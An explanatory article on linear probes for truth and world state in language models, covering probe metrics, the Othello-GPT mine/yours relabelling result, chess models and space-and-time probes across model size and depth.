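# When linear probes for truth and world state begin to work as language models train and scale

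## What a linear probe measures and when it counts as working

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or which disc lies on a square of a game board. Alain and Bengio proposed the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as a prominent way to analyse language models, the networks that predict the next word of a text.

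A probe for truth can do little better than guessing on a small model, or on a large one early in its training, and then succeed when researchers repeat the same procedure on a larger or longer-trained model. The weaker model may lack the information, or may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. The experimenter may also have read the wrong layer or had too few labelled examples. Telling these explanations apart requires being clear about what a probe measures and what researchers mean when they report that it works.

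### Where the numbers come from

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream and usually probe it there.

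Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. They took the vector at the last token of the statement, the full stop, as most work on truth probes does. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole sentence.

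The activations depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can probe it as though it were a separate model.

### The probe itself

Write x for the activation vector of one statement. The probe computes

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w·x is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can serve as the probability that the statement is true. To train the probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, store the activations, and look for the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a common version, which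 minimises

−(1/N) Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + α‖w‖²,

with y = 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The last term penalises large weights. It matters because a vector of 4,096 numbers gives the probe so much freedom that, with a few hundred examples, it can usually fit any labelling at all, including a random one. Only the score on held-out examples means anything.

The model's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing what they measure. Fitting the probe is also a convex problem, with no local optima worse than the global one, so a bad score is rarely due to a failure in the fitting.

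A linear probe measures linear separability, not the amount of information in a layer. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, yet Alain and Bengio found that their probes' error in identifying the object in an image fell from 0.99 at the input of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to 0.31 at its last block. The network had rearranged information already in the pixels into a form that a weighted sum could use.

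In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed the mass-mean probe, which, unlike logistic regression, needs no optimisation to choose a direction. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The two methods can choose different directions, as four made-up points in two dimensions can show.

| Statement | Activation (x₁, x₂) | Logistic score, x₁ − x₂ | Mass-mean score, 2x₁ |
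|---|---|---|---|
| True, about Europe | (4, 3) | 1 | 8 |
| False, about Europe | (2, 3) | −1 | 4 |
| True, about Asia | (−2, −3) | 1 | −4 |
| False, about Asia | (−4, −3) | −1 | −8 |

In this toy model, truth moves a point two units to the right, while topic moves it six units right and six up. The true points average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which is exactly the effect of truth. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the boundary with the widest margin, here the diagonal x₂ = x₁, so its direction is (1, −1). Topic doesn't affect a point's score along that direction, and the probe classifies all four points correctly. The mass-mean probe, however, ranks the false European statement above the true Asian one.

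Marks and Tegmark correct this for new data of the same kind as the training data by multiplying θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary for reasons unrelated to truth. They prove that, given unlimited data and equal spread in both classes, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds.

### AUROC and probe error

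AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The table contains four possible pairs of one true and one false statement. The logistic scores put all four pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 1. The mass-mean scores put three in the right order, for 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but scores the negative examples higher.

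Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, so the two probes here have errors of 0 and 0.25. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, plot error because improvements are hard to see when AUROC is near its maximum of 1. For example, a rise in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error, from 0.02 to 0.01.

Unlike accuracy, AUROC also does not depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false". Suppose someone trains a probe on only the two European statements and places the cut-off halfway between them, at x₁ = 3. Both Asian statements then fall on the "false" side, so accuracy on that pair is 50 percent. The AUROC is still 1 because the true statement scores higher than the false one. Whether a probe counts as failing on a new topic can therefore depend on the metric, and on whether the experimenter first subtracted each dataset's average, as Marks and Tegmark do.

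### Four things "working" can mean

The weakest claim is that a probe beats an untrained baseline on data like the training data. The baseline is the same probe on the same architecture with random weights, and only the gain over it can be attributed to training. This baseline is often surprisingly accurate. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through random layers cut probe error from 8 to 2 percent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model, classified the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy.

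Even that gain can come from wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the letter and word sequences of published true/false datasets, without using a language model. They reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on sentences stating that one number is larger or smaller than another. A score of 0.98 from a truth probe trained and tested on such sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the probe detects truth.

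Transfer is a stricter test, because the probe must work on topics or sentence forms absent from its training data. Wording learned on one dataset seldom helps on another. When Garg moved his text-only classifier from number comparisons to Spanish–English translations, its score dropped to 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97. The probes therefore closed (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94 percent, of the gap between the text-only score and a perfect score. But transfer can be partial, and a large model does not guarantee it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports good transfer among five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, yet a probe trained on one type of lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

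A probe that classifies well may still be relying on information that the model never uses. To test for this, researchers intervene by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Marks and Tegmark show the model a statement followed by "This statement is:" and add the truth direction to the activations of false statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

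The toy example shows why accuracy does not settle this. Adding the mass-mean direction to the false European statement at (2, 3) moves it to (4, 3), where the true one is. Moving it along the logistic direction until the probe gives it the same score as the true statement puts it at (3, 2), where there is no statement. The logistic probe is the better classifier, but its direction is worse for turning a false statement into a true one. Something similar happens in real models. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, two probes trained on the same city facts had similar accuracy on the test statements, but the mass-mean probe scored 0.77 at turning false into true and the other scored 0.13.

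The most demanding standard is success with few labels. Given enough examples, a probe can find a weak signal amid much larger variation, so a feature it can find with a few dozen is more prominent than one that takes thousands. Wu and Wei tested a probe that reads every layer at every token, using a truth dataset in which the true and false versions differ only in the answer. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the probe needed about 6,200 labels to reach an error of 0.20 and about 16,000 to reach 0.15, and a million labels were not enough to reach 0.10. Whether a probe works on a model therefore depends on the label budget and the target error.

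A probe's success with few labels is impressive only when the wording of the text does not reveal the answer. Wu and Wei also probed public safety datasets, 14 of which they could check for word cues, and 32 labels were enough for an AUROC of 0.90 on 7 of those. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs also beat chance on all 14, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00.

### Why the onsets come apart

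The onset is the first checkpoint or model size at which a probe passes a stated criterion. The four criteria can have different onsets because each requires something different. Accuracy on familiar data requires only some direction that separates the examples. Transfer requires that direction to keep its meaning when the topic or grammar changes. An intervention works only if later layers respond to the direction, and a few labels are enough only if the signal is large compared with everything else that varies.

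Poulis and colleagues found that two of these criteria give different results within a single model, comparing layers instead of checkpoints. They trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 of 32, the probes were almost perfectly accurate on similar statements. But on negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia."), the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They were reliably wrong, probably because they tracked something like whether the city and the country belong together, which doesn't change when "not" is added. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way classified both kinds of statement correctly. Probes for truth therefore start working at layer 4 if they are tested on similar statements, but only after layer 10 if they must also transfer to negation.

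The onset also depends on the test data and the accuracy threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) defines the onset layer as the first layer where probe accuracy is at least 0.6, where chance is 0.5. With the same probing method, two datasets of moral judgements had onsets 4,000 training steps apart.

A probe can also pass a causal test while classifying truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark trained mass-mean probes on likely versus unlikely text, without truth labels. The probes were poor truth classifiers, but shifting the model's activations along their directions still changed its true-or-false outputs substantially, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

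### Size, training step and depth

Researchers can look for the point where a probe begins to work along three axes: model size, training step and layer depth. They can compare finished models with different numbers of weights, checkpoints of one model, or layers within a single forward pass, which is one trip of an input through the network, with the weights fixed. All three may show the same progression from surface features to abstract ones, and Marks and Tegmark tentatively suggest that depth mirrors scale, but this hypothesis needs testing on each axis separately. For example, knowing that a representation forms between layers 4 and 15 doesn't tell us when in training the model acquired the ability to form it.

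Confusing depth with model size can also produce false effects. With 100,000 labels, Wu and Wei found that the best layer for reading truth was 64 to 80 percent of the way through every Qwen2.5 model (layer 16 of 24 in the smallest and layer 64 of 80 in the largest). Reading the last layer instead raised probe error by 0.084 in the smallest model but only 0.018 in the largest. Comparing the two models at their last layers would therefore overstate the gap between them by about 0.07 and attribute an effect of depth to size. Comparing them at layer 16 would be no better, since that layer is two thirds of the way through the smallest model and a fifth of the way through the largest.

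Layers correspond across checkpoints of one model, so an experimenter can keep the layer fixed and vary only the training step. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) does this in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with a probe at layer 24 that identifies which of nine sentences carries an artificially injected signal. It separately records the model's own answer to the same question, because the probe may first detect the signal at a different checkpoint from the one where the model first answers correctly. A fixed setting may suit some checkpoints better than others. Here, the injection layer and strength were those at which the finished model answered best, so they may not suit the early checkpoints as well.

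## Othello-GPT: a probe that failed until its labels were changed

One well-studied probe failure, in Othello-GPT, had nothing to do with model size or training length. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained this small transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello to test whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence relies on surface statistics or builds a representation of the process behind the sequence. Othello suits the question because the moves determine the board exactly, so a short program can supply the correct label for every square after every move.

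### A transformer that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board, so knowing who played on a square is not enough to know whose disc is there now.

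Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and a game is a list of these tokens. The input contains no colours or rules, and nothing in it indicates that C4 is next to B4. The network has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per position. Li and colleagues trained one copy on about 112,000 championship games (80 percent of a collection of 140,526) and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves.

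The synthetic model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship model and 93.29 percent for the untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the synthetic model's low error rate. Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the game tree from the synthetic training data by leaving out every game that began with one particular opening move, and the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

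### Linear probes fail and nonlinear ones succeed

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Their linear probe, softmax(Wx), computes one weighted sum of the activations for each of the three classes, and the softmax function (the sigmoid's extension to more than two classes) turns these sums into probabilities. Their nonlinear probe, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), is a small neural network. It computes a first set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero (the ReLU step), and then combines the results into three scores.

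The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong on held-out data, by the layer whose output it read.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
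| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

At its best layer, the linear probe misclassified 20.4 percent of squares on the synthetic model, only 7 points better than on the untrained network. The nonlinear probe's error rate was as low as 1.7 percent, compared with 26.2 percent on the untrained network at the same layer.

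A rough calculation shows how little the linear probes had found. After t moves, 4 + t of the 64 squares hold a disc, which averages about 53 percent over a full game. (Li and colleagues give both 53 and 47 percent as the error of always answering "empty"; the disc count fits 53.) A probe that identified every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on about 26.5 percent of squares. The untrained network's linear probes had close to that error rate. Empty squares are easy to identify because, outside the centre, a square is empty until its token appears in the sequence, and a weighted sum can check for a token. If the synthetic model's best linear probe also found all the empty squares, its 20.4 percent error means it got the colour wrong for nearly four discs in ten.

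The two trained models also differed less than half as much in error rate with linear probes as with nonlinear ones. The best linear probes had errors of 23.6 percent for the championship model and 20.4 percent for the synthetic one, while the best nonlinear probes had errors of 9.4 and 1.7 percent. The synthetic training set was about 180 times bigger, but it also consisted of random moves instead of expert ones, so it is unclear how much of the larger gap comes from the number of games.

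Li and colleagues checked whether the model used the board state that the nonlinear probe decoded. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed, repeated the adjustment at each later layer, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors, counting both missing and wrongly included moves, fell from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and from 2.59 to 0.06 in 1,000 positions that it can't.

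The model therefore encoded the board and used this encoding to choose moves. Because linear probes had failed to extract it, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

### The same network with new labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the synthetic model's released weights and changed the question. Instead of black, white or empty, their linear probe had to say whether each square was MINE, YOURS or EMPTY, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. A black disc is therefore labelled MINE when black is to move and YOURS when white is. Their results, as percentages of squares correct, were:

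| Layer | Linear, randomly initialised GPT | Linear, BLACK/WHITE/EMPTY | Nonlinear, BLACK/WHITE/EMPTY | Linear, MINE/YOURS/EMPTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

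The linear probe never got past 75 percent accuracy with the old black and white labels, but it reached 99.6 percent with the new ones, better than the nonlinear probe had done with the old labels. If onset is defined as 90 percent accuracy, it occurs in the first row with the new labels and at no layer with the old ones.

The randomly initialised GPT scores 34 to 37 percent, which is less than a probe would get by always answering "empty" and about half of what Li and colleagues' untrained baseline scored. The gap between 35 and 99 therefore overstates the effect of training. The first row also seems to combine scores from different places in the network. Scores of 62 and 63 are plausible before the first layer, where the activations contain only the latest move and its position in the game, but 90.9 is too high for that point. Nanda and colleagues report elsewhere that a probe there could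 tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8 percent of the time. The MINE/YOURS/EMPTY scores probably start one layer later. This doesn't affect the main comparison, since the linear probe's old-label scores are flat from layer 1 onwards.

Garg's better baseline for the same model is a classifier that doesn't use the activations. Its only inputs are whether someone has played on the square, which player it was, how long ago, and a few other facts about the timing and position of moves. It does not compute which discs have changed colour. This classifier scored 0.80 on black/white/empty, so the linear probe's 0.74 on those labels is no evidence that the model tracks captures. On mine/theirs/empty, the same kind of classifier scored 0.81 and the linear probe 0.99. A linear probe can therefore recover nearly all the information about captures if the labels are relative to the player. Garg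 also found that a nonlinear probe did no better on these labels, scoring 0.98.

### Why black and white defeated a linear probe

Let s be the colour of the disc on some square and p the player to move, each coded as +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the model stores p and the product m = s·p, which is +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

| Player to move, p | Disc colour, s | Stored value, m = s·p |
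|---|---|---|
| Black, +1 | Black, +1 | +1, mine |
| Black, +1 | White, −1 | −1, yours |
| White, −1 | Black, +1 | −1, yours |
| White, −1 | White, −1 | +1, mine |

A probe for MINE just reads m. A linear probe for colour has to find numbers a, b and c such that a·m + b·p + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two rows with a black disc require

a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0,

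and adding these gives c > 0. The two rows with a white disc require

−a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0,

and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of numbers satisfies all four conditions. This is the exclusive-or problem, the standard example of a simple rule that no linear classifier can learn. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right, but logistic regression doesn't find even that. If the four cases are equally common, its best fit is a = b = c = 0, which gives every disc a probability of one half.

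The nonlinear probe, however, can use |m + p| as the score for black and |m − p| as the score for white. These scores are 2 and 0 for a black disc, where m = p, and 0 and 2 for a white disc, where m = −p. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), four hidden units are enough. So a nonlinear probe can succeed even when all of the model's features are linear, because the probe does the last step of the computation itself.

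Holding p fixed gives s = m on black's turns and s = −m on white's. If the explanation is right, a linear probe with the old labels should therefore work on either set of turns alone, and the two probes should point in opposite directions. Nanda ran this experiment in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the write-up of the original discovery, training separate probes on odd and even moves and leaving out the first and last few moves of each game. Both probes were close to perfect, and their directions were nearly negatives of each other. The odd-move probe also worked fairly well on even moves after Nanda swapped its black and white answers, though it was less accurate at the corners.

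The clue had come from a single neuron in layer 5. On odd moves it was active when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Nanda argues that relative colour is more natural for this model to represent, since it predicts moves for both sides. Swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's, so one set of rules covers both players.

According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted before this result that the nonlinear probe was computing its answer from linear features. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

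The failed linear probe and the successful one were applied to the same 8-layer network, with the same weights, trained on the same 20 million games. The first probe failed because Li and colleagues trained it to predict a variable that the model didn't represent linearly, although the model did represent a closely related variable that way.

### Changing the board by adding a vector

If the model uses the MINE and YOURS directions, changing a disc should not require gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues instead added a vector to the activation x at each layer, x′ = x + αd, where d is the probe's direction for the state they wanted on a square and α scales it. They ran 1,000 cases and counted errors in the predicted legal moves the same way Li and colleagues had.

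| Change to the board | No intervention | Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | Adding the linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These are average errors per case, so they don't show how often the intervention worked perfectly. Compared with no intervention, adding the vector reduced errors by about 96 percent when changing a colour and 99 percent when removing a disc. The vector had to be added at enough layers to have this effect, perhaps because the output of earlier layers otherwise still gave later layers information about the original board.

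However, the model doesn't always seem to need the whole board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues found more and more cases where the correct set of legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Probe accuracy also fell towards the end of the game. Late in a game, most squares are full and many of the remaining ones are legal moves, so the model may be able to find the legal moves with a simpler method. Yet adding the linear directions still worked in this part of the game, cutting the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. The lower probe accuracy may mean that the model no longer needs to compute every square, or that it has difficulty doing so; Nanda and colleagues could not tell which.

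In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues tested whether the model also holds a second linear copy of the board that these probes missed. They trained a probe on the output of layer 5, where it scored 99.4 percent, then removed that probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33 percent, which they take as chance for three classes. That is oddly low, since always answering "empty" should score higher if they counted all squares equally, but it gives no sign of a second copy.

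Storing the board this way takes up much of the residual stream. Nanda points out that two directions per square come to 128 of its 512 dimensions, although the model may pack them more tightly. He guesses that language models build such representations only when they improve next-token prediction enough and the model has enough capacity for them. We can't test that guess with Othello-GPT alone, because legal play depends so heavily on the board and the model has little else to represent.

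### Board probes and illegal moves in 2026

More recent work has treated the relative labels as standard. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested a linear board probe on 1,000 held-out games and measured accuracies of 0.9940 after layer 5, 0.9948 after layer 6 and 0.9943 after layer 7, numbering the layers from 0. Accuracy barely differs between these layers.

The probe can also be smaller than the usual set of 64 separate classifiers. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the square and the relative colour as separate concepts that combine to form each label. Cao and colleagues' version of this probe had 56,582 parameters and scored 0.9920 at layer 5, while the ordinary linear probe in the same comparison had 98,304 parameters and scored 0.9937.

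They mainly wanted to know whether the activations also reveal that a move breaks the rules. They distinguished moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. To train the probes, they took real game positions and replaced the move played with an illegal one, leaving the earlier moves unchanged. A linear probe at layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves with an accuracy of 0.8896 and an AUROC of 0.9418. Another probe, which also had to identify the type of violation, was right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

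That probe was weakest on moves onto occupied squares, which is surprising because a linear probe easily detects occupancy. The reason may be that the weaker probe reads the activations after the move, when the square holds a disc whether or not it was empty before. It could detect the violation only if the model retained information about the square's earlier state.

Cao and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures only how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and an unusually small shift counts as a sign of an illegal move. Its AUROC was about 0.68, which is better than chance but far below the trained probe's.

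When Cao and colleagues let the model generate 1,000 games, 885 were legal throughout, which works out at roughly one illegal move in 500. The trained probe's 11 percent error doesn't estimate how often the model confuses legal and illegal moves, because the probe was tested on a different task. It classified moves already in the input, half of which were illegal. Cao and colleagues also did not intervene along the legality directions. There is good evidence that the model uses the MINE and YOURS directions to choose its moves, but none so far that it uses the legality directions.

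## World-state probes across depth, size and training time

A linear probe trained with player-relative labels can recover the board state from the fully trained 8-layer Othello-GPT, but it might fail on a network with fewer layers, fewer weights or less training. In experiments on depth and size, probe accuracy has mostly improved gradually, with no clear threshold. There have been far fewer experiments on training time.

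### One layer is enough for most of the Othello board

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with 1 to 8 layers on more than 20 million games of random legal moves. Each layer had either 1 or 8 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The model with one layer and one head predicted a legal move about 95 percent of the time, and the larger models 98.6 to 99.9 percent of the time.

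In the 8-layer model, a linear probe classified squares as mine, yours or empty with 90.8 percent accuracy after the first layer, 99.1 percent after the fifth and 99.5 percent from the sixth onwards, almost the same as Nanda and colleagues had reported. First-layer accuracy was similar in models with 1, 4 and 8 layers, so the one-layer model must also have scored around 91 percent.

The score of 91 percent with one layer is only 10 points above Garg's baseline, which scored 81 percent on the same kind of labels without using activations. If the two tests are comparable, one layer closes about half of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and six layers close about 97 percent of it. Hazineh and colleagues also found attention heads, even in a one-layer model, that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. These heads can record who first played on each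 square. The later layers probably add the further computation needed to work out which discs have since changed colour.

They then intervened at one layer at a time. They chose two possible moves from a position, played the second, and changed the activations so that the probe decoded the board the first would have produced. If the model uses the decoded board, its scores for the next move should now resemble those it gives after the first move. Over 50 games, the intervention worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers of the 8-layer model, where the probe was close to its most accurate. It also failed in the one-layer model, but a model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one.

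Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the probe finds a linear representation of the board in the one-layer model, but that the model doesn't use it to choose moves. Their experiment can't establish this, because they changed the activations after the model's only layer. The only step left after that layer is essentially a weighted sum that turns activations into move scores. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares (an opposing disc on one square and one's own disc beyond it), which a weighted sum of separate squares can't compute. So the model couldn't use even a perfect board representation at that point to work out which moves are legal. The same problem applies to changing activations after the last layer of any deeper model.

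Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, studied which aspects of the board appear in which layers of trained 8-layer models. Despite the title, they did not compare stages of training. Linear probe accuracy again rose from layer to layer. They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. These features mostly concerned corners and edges in layer 1, and the central squares, where discs change colour often, became more prominent in layers 2 and 4.

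Features that predicted whether a disc was stable, meaning that no later move could capture it, were most common in layers 2 to 4. The best one, with an AUROC of 0.95, was for a corner square. A corner disc is always stable, so the feature may only detect that the corner is occupied. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their "stability" features may instead track arrangements of corners and edges.

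### Chess models of two sizes

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two character-level transformers on the text of 16 million human chess games. A linear probe assigned each square to one of 13 classes, one for empty squares and one for each of the six piece types on each side. To make the labels relative to the player, Karvonen trained separate probes for white's moves and black's. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on both chess models and Othello-GPT had failed when the labels used absolute colours.

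| | 8 layers, 25 million weights | 16 layers, 50 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squares correct, trained model (%) | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Squares correct, untrained model (%) | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Player's skill class correct, trained model (%) | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Player's skill class correct, untrained model (%) | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Legal moves after removing a piece, no intervention (%) | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Legal moves after removing a piece, with intervention (%) | 90.4 | 92.0 |

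Probe error was 0.4 percent in the larger model and 0.9 percent in the smaller one. The skill probe, which distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, improved by a similarly small amount. The larger model won 64 percent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, and the smaller model won 46 percent. Both models are far past any point where the probes could plausibly have begun to work, so comparing them can't locate that point.

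The smaller model's board probe peaked at layer 6, while the larger model didn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 12. Both layers are three quarters of the way through their networks, so comparing the models at layer 6 would again have mixed the effects of depth and size. In Othello, by contrast, first-layer accuracy hardly depended on how many layers followed.

A linear probe can also read very little board information from the first layer of a chess model, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Tracking a chess board probably takes more steps of computation than tracking an Othello board. Othello discs stay on their squares and only change colour, whereas chess pieces move, and "Nf3" gives a knight's destination but usually not its starting square. The chess model must also assemble each move from separate characters. So a one-layer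 chess model might well fail a test that a one-layer Othello model passes.

To intervene, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations. The intervention succeeded if the model's move was legal on the board without that piece. Karvonen also tried this at single layers of the smaller model, and the success rate was 7.7 percent at the first layer, 85.5 percent at the fifth and 42.5 percent at the last. The last-layer rate is almost the same as the rate without an intervention, as expected if the change comes too late for the network to use it.

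Karvonen chose human games partly because Nanda and colleagues' linear methods had worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games. He suspected that the Othello collection was too small, so he used about 120 times as many chess games. The chess result shows that a model trained on human games can learn a board representation that linear probes can read, but it doesn't prove that too few games caused the poor Othello result.

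### Seven model families on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven families of models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used the smallest GPT-2 and versions of the last three with about 7 billion weights. They also varied the number of games. These are the error rates on synthetic games for the versions without prior language training:

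| Games in the training set | Illegal top predictions, range over seven families (%) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.6–73.6 |
| 20,000 | 23.7–37.8 |
| 200,000 | 13.6–21.2 |
| 2 million | 7.7–16.3 |
| Full set (about 24 million before test games) | below 0.1 |

With 20,000 games, larger versions within a family made fewer errors. With the full set, the smallest GPT-2 did as well as models dozens of times its size, to the precision reported. Prior training on language often raised the error rate, for example from 21.2 to 45.0 percent for Flan-T5 with 200,000 games.

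But a legal-move rate is not a probe result, and Yuan and Søgaard did not train board probes. They looked for linear maps that align one model's final-layer activations with another's, and measured how similar the aligned vectors were. On synthetic games, the average cosine similarity (where 1 means two vectors point the same way) ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 when they fitted the map without matched examples. They regard this similarity as more direct evidence of a board representation than the earlier probes provided.

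That seems too strong. The aligned models had seen only 20,000 games, and GPT-2 still chose illegal moves 27 percent of the time and BART 32 percent. Yet the similarity between the two was 0.91. Networks that read the same moves and learn to predict the same next moves could have similar activations without either representing the board correctly. So the study helps show how much data legal play requires, but it doesn't show when a board probe starts to work.

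### Places and dates in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text offer a wider range of sizes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people, artworks and news events through Llama-2 models and fitted linear regressions to the activations at the last token. The probes predicted latitude and longitude, or a date. Unlike a chess position, these facts are fixed, but the input still implies them without stating them.

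The table gives R² on held-out names, measured at 60 percent of each network's depth. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

| What the linear probe predicts | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
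| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Every row improves with model size. The obscure locations in New York start lowest and show the largest relative gain. If we set the cut-off for working at 0.3, the New York probe begins to work between 13 and 70 billion weights, while the worldwide probe already works at 7 billion. Both probes use the same networks, so the apparent size threshold depends heavily on the facts being probed.

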